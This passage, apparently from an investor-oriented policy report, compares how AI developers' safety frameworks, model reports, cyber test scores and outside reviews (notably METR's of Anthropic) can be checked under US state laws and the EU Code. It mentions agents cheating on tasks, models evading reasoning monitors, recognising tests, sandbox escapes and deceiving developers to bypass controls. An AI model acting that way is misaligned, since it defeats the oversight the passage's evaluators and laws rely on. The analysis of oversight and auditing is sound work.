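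Gaps at other companies are just as visible. The index's reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of its executives, and they found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a release decision.

Before signing, an investor can ask the company about each gap: who can stop a release, what test score would trigger that decision, and when it expects to reach that score. A buyer of a large stake could also write the answers into the purchase agreement, an option small shareholders rarely have. The company would then owe the investor a duty that neither state law imposes.

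### The companies choose what to promise

Critics reply that frameworks contain only what companies decide to put in them. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intent", whereas managing catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues that the law holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to check that they comply.

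Making promises binding may also make them vaguer. A company that writes down a precise threshold gives a state prosecutor something to enforce, while a company that promises "appropriate" safeguards gives away much less. This can mislead an investor who judges companies by how often they break their word. Suppose that company A, the safer of the two in the earlier example, makes 20 checkable commitments and breaks each with a probability of 5%. Company B makes only two and breaks each with a probability of 25%. The expected number of broken commitments is:

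- Company A: 20 × 0.05 = 1
- Company B: 2 × 0.25 = 0.5

An investor who picks the company with fewer breaches, and tosses a coin if they tie, has only about a 36% chance of picking the safer company, assuming breaches are independent. Under the earlier formula, 9 − 6*q*, the expected loss is then about $6.9 million, compared with $6 million for an investor who ignores the frameworks and tosses a coin. The investor would do better to count each company's checkable commitments and then look at the share it breaks.

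Firm promises can also distort a company's assessments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since admitting to them could have forced a slowdown. He did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. Still, a strict threshold depends on the quality of the test, which the company usually runs itself. Investors contribute to this pressure. Gallagher cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that the people funding billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate commitments that reduce their returns.

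Gallagher proposes taking the drafting of standards away from the companies. In accounting, FASB writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it, whereas an AI developer writes the rules it must follow. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, says SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Ball may be right about what legislators should do, but without common thresholds an investor can't compare OpenAI's Tier 2 with another company's second tier.

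Investors can partly compare frameworks through outside graders, who score them all against the same list. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applied 65 criteria to twelve frameworks. Anthropic scored highest at 35% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. These scores predate Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's legal framework. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, grades for safety frameworks ranged from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral, with OpenAI at C+ and Google DeepMind at C. The reviewers found that even the fuller frameworks written for the new laws had "weak teeth", and that some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions.

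An investor can use such grades to see which company has written the better framework, but they are a poor guide to how its models behave. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had published no framework, got D- in that category, and Meta got C- for the one it had published. Under "current harms", which includes models' scores on public safety tests, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got C- and Meta got D-. That category also covers privacy, watermarking and military use, so it measures much besides catastrophic risk. Still, an investor comparing Meta with the other two companies would have reached opposite conclusions from the two categories.

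## Whether model reports can be compared across companies

A model report covers a single model, unlike a safety framework, and usually comes out the day the model does. Model reports contain the companies' test results, so they offer more performance evidence than any other document the laws make public. That evidence helps an investor choose between developers only if the developers test similar things in similar ways.

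### What the rules require in a report

Both state laws require a model report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. New York's original act had no such requirement, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and the amendments added one based on California's. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must give only the basic facts listed earlier, so it could publish a lawful report without mentioning any safety tests.

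Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, as Morrison Foerster explains. Under the California text archived by AGORA, they must also summarise any other steps they took to follow their framework for that model. A developer may put all this in a longer document, such as the "system cards" that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their major models. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

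The laws do not require these summaries to include numbers, name the tests or describe the testing conditions. One developer could write that its model stayed below the company's own threshold, another could publish 50 scores, and both would comply.

The EU Code requires much more. A signatory's Model Report must contain all test results relevant to systemic risk and explain how the company ran and scored each test and how it drew out the model's full abilities. The report must compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when its abilities are fully drawn out. It must also explain why the company considers the risk acceptable and what could invalidate that explanation.

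| Content | State laws: smaller frontier developers | State laws: large frontier developers | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | None | Summary | All relevant results |
| How the company ran and scored its tests | None | None | Required |
| Samples of what the model produced | None | None | At least five random samples per test |
| Outside evaluators | None | Extent of their involvement | Their available reports, or reasons for having none |
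| Reasons for going ahead with the model | None | None | Required |
| Main reader | Public | Public | AI Office |

As with frameworks, a signatory may not have to publish even a summary of its European report. If it does, the summary need only describe the results and safeguards in general terms, and the company may remove sensitive commercial information. An investor negotiating a large stake could still ask to read the full report in confidence. Two full reports would be far easier to compare than two public system cards.

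### Cyber offence at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Cyber offence, a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, is a good risk to compare because all three companies test for it and outsiders have built shared tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic both released flagship models in November 2026. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026, quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was better than its predecessor at discovering vulnerabilities (cited in Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026). An investor can't rank the companies from these two statements, because OpenAI compared its model with a threshold and Anthropic compared its model with an older one.

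The September versions of the same models allow a closer comparison because both companies used some of the same tests. The scores below come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a summary of that model's launch. The Google column draws on its November 2025 safety report for Gemini 3 Pro. Google has since released Gemini 4, so the column shows how Google reports this risk, not how capable its current models are.

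| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic only |
| Threshold | "Critical", defined in words | Cyber section separate from the section on policy thresholds (5.2 card) | "Critical capability level", with a lower alert level | No |
| Conclusion | Critical threshold reached | Strongest cyber abilities of any model Anthropic had released | Alert level reached, critical level not reached | No |
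| Tests | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SRE-Bench, SEC-Bench Pro | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 | Hacking exercises built by Google | Two tests shared by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| ExploitGym score | 42.4% | 30.4% | None | Only if the conditions matched |
| Safeguards | Off during the tests | Stricter on Fable than on Mythos | Different tests, so no match possible | Unclear |

#### Thresholds

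OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes two ways a model can reach the Critical threshold. It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Critical is a level in OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework, while the company's legal framework uses numbered tiers.

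The word "Critical" may appear in OpenAI's report and not in another company's only because OpenAI has a formal cyber level for a model to cross. An investor comparing the two might take the word as a sign that OpenAI's model is more dangerous.

Detailed figures don't solve the problem if the company doesn't say which figure would have changed its conclusion. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's biology results and agreed that the model had not reached the next threshold, but asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered" it. According to the card, 13 of 16 participants in one exercise said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model, and graders in another assessment rated none of the expert teams' reports above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Readers can't tell from these results how close the model came to the threshold.

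#### Safeguards

The ExploitGym scores seem best suited to direct comparison because they use the same test and unit. They differ by 12 percentage points, but noze notes that OpenAI measured its highest cyber scores without the safeguards in the product customers use.

Anthropic's figure is harder to interpret because the company sells one model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, whereas organisations must apply to use Mythos. The September pair worked the same way. noze lists the 30.4% under Fable 5.1, but Anthropic discusses ExploitGym in its September card as a test on which Mythos 5.1 did well. Safeguards could account for much of the 12-point gap if the score came from the model with strict safeguards, but the gap is better evidence of a difference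 in ability if the score came from the model without them.

Safeguards can change a model's scores even on ordinary work. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a coding test, because cyber safeguards affected tasks unrelated to hacking. In an earlier version, Fable 5, a filter passed the hardest tasks to a weaker Anthropic model, so a score for "Fable" could partly reflect the weaker model's work.

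An investor needs results both with and without safeguards. Results without safeguards indicate how much damage a thief could do with the model, or what might happen if a user got around the safeguards. Results with safeguards indicate what an ordinary customer can do. The European report must include a comparison along these lines, but the state laws do not require one.

#### Attempts and test versions

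Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% at the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If a rival reported 60% at the first attempt and OpenAI reported only the four-attempt figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model would appear to be ahead despite solving fewer tasks at the first attempt.

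A reader can't correct for this with a formula. If GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts were independent, with the same 55.9% chance of success on every task, its four-attempt score would be

1 − (1 − 0.559)⁴ ≈ 96%

The actual figure was 68.7%, presumably because some tasks were too hard for the model no matter how many times it tried. Only the company or someone who reruns the test can provide the missing number.

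The version of the test can matter even more. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version labelled June–August 2026. OpenAI had been concerned about contamination, where a model has already seen a test's answers in its training data, and also used an internal test. The newer problems may also be harder, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. Whatever the cause, two companies could both report an "ExploitBench score" while using versions that give very different results.

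#### Which way the number points

Even scores from perfectly matched tests would not rank the companies by safety. A model that is better at finding software flaws is more dangerous in an attacker's hands, but defenders will also pay for it. Anthropic presented better vulnerability discovery as a product improvement. A higher score could raise an investor's estimates of both revenue and risk, and the effect on risk depends on who can use the model and how well the safeguards work.

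The ranking of two companies can also depend on which of their models are compared. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8% on CyberGym, another shared test, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.5, scored lower, at 81.8%, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for approved defenders, scored higher, at 85.6%.

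### Reports from the same company over time

Model reports are better for tracking changes in one company's models than for comparing companies. OpenAI compares each new model with its last. In its November card, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, and showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. OpenAI also found that resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) had worsened, and it changed which requests the models refuse.

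In its September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". An investor could easily miss this change in the 200-page document. The company attributed it to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Other companies may not mean the same thing by "low", but investors have reason to ask questions when a company raises its own risk rating.

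An investor comparing GPT-6 Astra with a later model would need to know which version of each test OpenAI used. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September. By 22 September, according to the change log in the card's web version, the company had updated some of its alignment tests and added results on the new versions in an appendix.

### One tester using the same tests for everyone

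An outsider who runs the same tests on every company's models can avoid many of these problems. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 with results on how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Company | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
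| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

This evidence measures the performance of named companies in a common unit, which no set of system cards does. An investor choosing between OpenAI and xAI could use it to ask xAI's management a specific, current question.

The tracker separates xAI's Grok from the top two models much more convincingly than it separates those two from each other. If all 25 scenarios count equally, an agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, and an agent that cheated one time in five in that scenario and never elsewhere would score 0.8%. The whole difference between OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore come from a single scenario, and a different choice of scenarios might remove or reverse it. Grok's 50.9% can't come from one scenario, because a score that high requires cheating in at least 13.

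Google's results show why a company has no single score. If a company handled 90% of its traffic with a model that cheated 62.8% of the time and the rest with one that cheated 8.0% of the time, its rate weighted by use would be about 57%. With the shares reversed, it would be about 13%. The state laws do not require developers to publish how much use each model gets.

The ranking also leaves out most of what could cause a catastrophe. A cheating rate doesn't measure how much a model could help with a cyberattack or a weapon, how well a company protects its model weights, or what its unreleased models do inside the company. It also counts trivial and dangerous shortcuts equally unless the tester weights them. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in the table, yet OpenAI places it at the Critical level for cybersecurity. If the model often recognises when it is being tested, its rate may be low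 partly because it behaves better during tests. Investors also have reason to ask whether the tester sells services to any of the companies it ranks.

Outside testing sometimes covers only one company. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the security firm's work with OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) in the firm's FrontierCyber suite, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). That is strong evidence of a jump in ability at OpenAI, but investors get no figures for Anthropic or Google to compare it with.

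### What the scorecards measure

Two well-known scorecards rate companies against the same criteria. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14.

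The index measures openness, so a company could score well by publishing alarming results in full. Openness still has some value to investors, who can price a known problem more easily than an unknown one. But IBM's lead over the frontier laboratories is not evidence that its models are less likely to cause a catastrophe.

The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 index added new indicators and rated Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the fall does not mean that every company became more secretive. It also came out before SB 53's duties began, so its scores can't reflect the model reports that the act now requires.

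The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026 comes closer to answering an investor's question, because its experts grade safety practices, taking into account some test results and the frameworks written for the new laws. However, each letter grade is an expert's judgement of several kinds of evidence at once. An investor who wants to know why one company got a C+ and another a C has to go back to the underlying documents, which still differ in the tests they report and the conditions under which those tests were run.

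Neither scorecard can supply results that companies don't publish. If a law required two developers to report the same test under the same conditions, graders could use the figures immediately.

### Would standard tests help?

One argument against putting standard tests into law is that they would soon be out of date. The Zero Energy range, a test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is an example. It is a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, so a model has to find its own. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes AISI's tests of three OpenAI models on the range with cyber safeguards off. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. AISI had expected its hardest test to hold "for a lot longer", Shanklin (2026) reports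 in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

If a statute had named Zero Energy as the national standard, that standard would already be losing its value, because a test can't rank the leading models once they all pass every time. ExploitBench has the same problem now that one model has scored 100% on it.

This is a strong argument against writing particular tests into a statute, which legislators may take years to amend, but a weaker one against common tests that an expert body revises. Investors in a funding round need to compare companies at one date, and a test that stays useful for only six months still allows that. Test designers can also replace old problems with new ones. For example, the model with a perfect score on the original ExploitBench failed more than half of the newer version. If designers test the same models on both versions, readers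 can link the two sets of scores. Irregular groups its challenges by predicted difficulty so that some remain unsolved as models improve.

The other objection is that companies would train their models to pass the test. A company could improve its score this way without making its model any safer, and the riskier company might have more reason to try. In the earlier example of companies A and B, suppose the test identifies the safer company 80% of the time when neither has trained for it. The investor's expected loss is then 9 − 6 × 0.8, or $4.2 million, compared with $6 million for a coin toss. Now suppose there is a 25% chance that company B has trained for the test so well that it always scores higher. The test then identifies the safer company only 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%, of the time, and the expected loss rises to $5.4 million. A coin toss would be better only if the chance of such training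 exceeded 37.5%.

A test that companies sometimes game can still be useful, as long as investors don't treat it as proof of safety. Keeping the questions secret would make gaming harder, but outsiders couldn't rerun the test, and investors would have to trust whoever held the questions. Letting companies choose their own tests doesn't solve the problem either, because a company can pick the ones its model already does well on.

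A more modest rule would standardise what companies say about their tests. They would report each result with the versions of the model and the test, the safeguards in place, the number of attempts, who ran the test, and the score that would have crossed the company's threshold. These items would stay useful when the tests changed. Large developers that signed the EU Code already have to give most of them to the AI Office, so the extra work would be small. New York's new office may be able to require them through its power to add publication duties. With that information, an investor could tell whether the 12-point gap on ExploitGym was real. Investors still could not compare Google's results on its in-house exercises with anyone else's until another company ran the same exercises.

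## Who checks the published claims

A safety framework or model report is a company's account of itself. Investors can rely on it more if someone independent has examined the models, test records or staff conduct and published the findings. California and New York let developers decide whether to arrange such a review. The EU Code requires outside checks, with some exceptions, and Illinois will require them from 2028.

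### What the laws require

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to disclose their use of outside evaluators in their frameworks and model reports, but doesn't require them to use any. A company could report that no outside evaluators helped test a model and still comply. New York has the same rule. Legislators in both states dropped an audit requirement during drafting.

Signatories to the EU Code must have qualified independent evaluators test a model that carries systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip the independent tests if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not appoint one. A company that cannot appoint an evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risk is acceptable. A flagship model with new abilities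 is unlikely to count as similarly safe, but companies may well rely on the failed-search exception because few organisations can test such models.

Illinois requires audits, and Levi and colleagues describe it as the only one of the three states to do so. A large frontier developer must hire an independent third party for a yearly audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor needs technical expertise in frontier model safety and must examine whether the company met its duties under the act and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General.

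An Illinois audit could settle questions that outsiders can't, such as whether a company carried out the yearly review of its framework. It should also provide some evidence of compliance in California and New York, because the three laws are so alike that Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a de facto national standard. But an auditor can only check a company against its own promises, so a company with a vague framework will have an easier audit.

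The standard for passing is also loose. The auditor must say whether the company "substantially complied" and, if it did not, explain each deviation. A company could therefore pass with minor breaches that never appear in the published report, even though small failures are often the earliest sign of carelessness.

| Regime | Must an outsider check? | What would the public see? |
|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | No | The company's description of any outside checks |
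| New York: RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | The company's description of any outside checks |
| EU: Code of Practice | Yes, unless an exception applies | At most a summary; the AI Office gets the evaluators' available reports |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Yes, every year | A redacted audit report with a summary |

### What companies may remove

Besides the trade-secret and security grounds described earlier, SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to comply with another law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and must keep the redacted information for five years. Illinois requires audit reports to be kept for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

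No official has to approve a redaction before publication. A company could say it removed test details for security reasons, and readers would not know whether the results were good or bad. Trade secret redactions are probably the hardest for an outsider to challenge, since almost any fact about how a company trains its models might help a rival. The five-year rule helps a prosecutor, who can demand the full text later, more than it helps an investor who has to decide this month.

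These rules apply to the documents that the law requires a company to publish, but not to reports that outside evaluators write under their own names. What an evaluator's report may contain depends on its contract with the company, and METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much the contract terms matter.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic published a Risk Report on 14 August 2026 covering its models from February to July. The report is 186 pages long, according to a blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In it, Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in one of its chemical and biological weapons filters for eleven months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers several other admissions, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. According to the table of contents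 of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment of misalignment risk, but that was not an outside check.

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, then reviewed two parts of the report on quite different terms.

#### The October review of misalignment risk

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's first verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

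The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Both points should affect how an investor reads a "low" risk rating. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do much harm, the rating may no longer hold once a more capable model is released. Anthropic released new flagship models in September and November. And if Anthropic's methods would produce a "low" rating whether the risk was low or moderate, the rating gives an investor little evidence of which it is.

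#### The November review of automated research

The other review covered automated research and development (R&D), in which AI systems help build their successors. Investors have reason to care about its pace because it could produce dangerous capabilities before a company has safeguards ready, and it could also put the company ahead of its competitors.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's policy.

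METR had far more evidence this time, including a private version of the Risk Report and extensive internal data that Anthropic shared. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of this evidence: training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. METR also used it to produce a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. At those speeds, a year's worth of the earlier progress would take between four and nine months.

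Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An investor negotiating a large stake could use that table as a list of what to ask for.

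Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, but METR had only Anthropic's account to go on. In November METR could examine the evidence behind that account, but the public can't follow most of its reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the redacted evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement. METR reports that, even with full access, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about how to weigh it.

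#### What the public version left out

Anthropic acknowledged in the public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this in the financial press on the day of publication. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that wording with the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

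The public wording is equally consistent with a speed-up of 1.97 and one of 1.2. Work that used to take a year would take about six months at 1.97 and ten months at 1.2. An investor planning around the release of the next model would want to know which figure is closer to the truth.

| Subject | Public report, August 2026 | What METR's reviews added |
|---|---|---|
| Research speed-up | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | 1.97 on one leading indicator |
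| Risk from automated R&D | Low | Low, but the early-warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |
| Risk from misaligned models | Low | Probably low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities |
| Monitoring of models | Some examples withheld | Withheld examples suggested weaker monitoring than the public evidence did |

None of this means Anthropic published anything untrue. California can fine a developer for certain false statements, but a true statement can still leave out what a reader most needs. The sentence about the factor of two looks weak on completeness, which is part of FASB's standard of faithful representation.

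METR published its reviews 67 and 83 days after the Risk Report, so an investor who bought shares on 1 October would have had only Anthropic's own account. Five days after the November review, Anthropic stated in its amended prospectus that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

#### An earlier warning about the evidence

On 8 May, METR (2026) reviewed the R&D section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no".

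With only the company's report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own tests. An investor who reads only the headline of such a review sees an evaluator endorsing the company. The evaluator's assessment of the company's evidence is more useful, because it helps the investor judge how far to trust the company's next report.

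#### No law required the reviews

Anthropic did all of this voluntarily. SB 53 would have required it only to describe any outside assessment it used. New York's requirements had not taken effect, and Illinois's audits were more than a year away. The EU Code comes closest to requiring this kind of review. It calls for outside tests of a model, but it doesn't require anyone to publish a critique of the company's risk report.

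The practice grew out of Anthropic's voluntary policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the first report of this kind. It was published alongside a review by METR, as practice for obligations that the policy might later impose. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's.

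Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings but can no longer veto publication. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

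No law requires these reviews, so rivals can skip them, which makes developers hard to compare. Readers know of several weaknesses in Anthropic's risk report because Anthropic let METR look for them. A developer that allowed no outside review would have no such criticism on record, and an investor who counted criticisms would rank it as safer. It would be more sensible to treat a missing review as a gap in the evidence and ask the company why there isn't one.

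METR came closer to a like-for-like check with the pilot assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all within the same month. These companies also took part voluntarily.

### Auditors under the White House accord

More companies may soon have outside auditors. In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, the White House set a deadline of 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed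 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by then.

The companies only have to hire auditors by the new year, so investors should not expect findings by then. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, on 31 January 2027. The companies may therefore sign contracts with auditors before those standards are settled.

It is still unclear whether the results will be public, because a pledge to work with an auditor does not commit a company to publishing the findings. Anthropic has said that METR will publish its risk assessments, but that promise covers only one evaluator at one company. If the other five companies keep their auditors' reports private, investors will learn only that an audit took place, which is fairly weak process evidence.

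Published reports might not be comparable either. An auditor at one company could check whether staff followed a procedure, while an evaluator at another tested how its models behaved, and both checks would seem to fit the pledge. The accord also would not help an investor compare the six companies with Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral, which signed the EU Code but are not among the six.

### Can an auditor that the company chooses be independent?

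In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, it has too few staff, and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks many of the people involved would fail the independence rules that bind accountants.

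An auditor that depends on a client's fees also has a reason to keep the client happy. In Illinois the developer will hire its own auditor, and companies will do the same under the accord. This concern probably applies less to METR than to a commercial firm, because METR is a nonprofit that seeks donations. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments over six months of 2026. But METR acknowledges that AI companies provide it with access to models and with tokens, the units of use that customers normally pay for, and it can't easily get these elsewhere.

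METR's record is the best reply to Gyges, because an evaluator anxious to please would have found fewer problems or published fewer of them. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and "far from adequate" in October, when Anthropic could have blocked publication. In November it concluded that the company had plausibly crossed a threshold in its own policy. METR also tests companies' defences. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research, turned up more.

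Outsiders also need the company's cooperation to see anything important. Requiring evaluators to have no contact with AI companies would exclude many of the people who understand the technology. Under Anthropic's own standard for independence, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. Investors use the audited accounts of listed companies even though those companies also pay their auditors.

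However, that comparison also supports Gyges's point about authority. In the United States, a public regulator inspects the firms that audit listed companies, and the law restricts what else those firms may sell to the companies they audit. AI evaluators have no equivalent regulator or restrictions. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic could end METR's access, while a bank cannot remove its supervisors. METR's record is good evidence that it will publish bad news, but much weaker evidence that an auditor another company hires in December will do the same.

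The company's choice of auditor does most damage when the company can also choose which findings to release. Take a review that comes out favourable 80% of the time at company A, the safer of the two in the earlier example, and 40% of the time at company B. An investor who doesn't know which company is which, and sees one favourable review, should put the chance that it concerns company A at

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 67%

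Now let each company hire three evaluators and publish only the kindest verdict. If the reviews are independent, the chance of at least one favourable verdict is:

- Company A: 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%
- Company B: 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4%

The same favourable review now raises the investor's estimate from 50% to only about 56%. A company can remove most of this doubt by naming its evaluators before they report and giving up the right to block what they write. Anthropic has done both with METR, though it can still redact METR's reports. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would require a rival to do the same.

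## Incident reports and when investors learn of incidents

Investors can learn how well a company's safeguards should work from an outside review, and how well they worked in practice from an incident. California and the EU already require developers to report some incidents to officials, and New York will from 2027. Most of what the public knows about the AI incidents of 2026 came from sources other than these reports.

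### What developers must report

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. Under the California text archived by AGORA, it is any of these events:

1. someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
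2. a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
4. a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and does so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour

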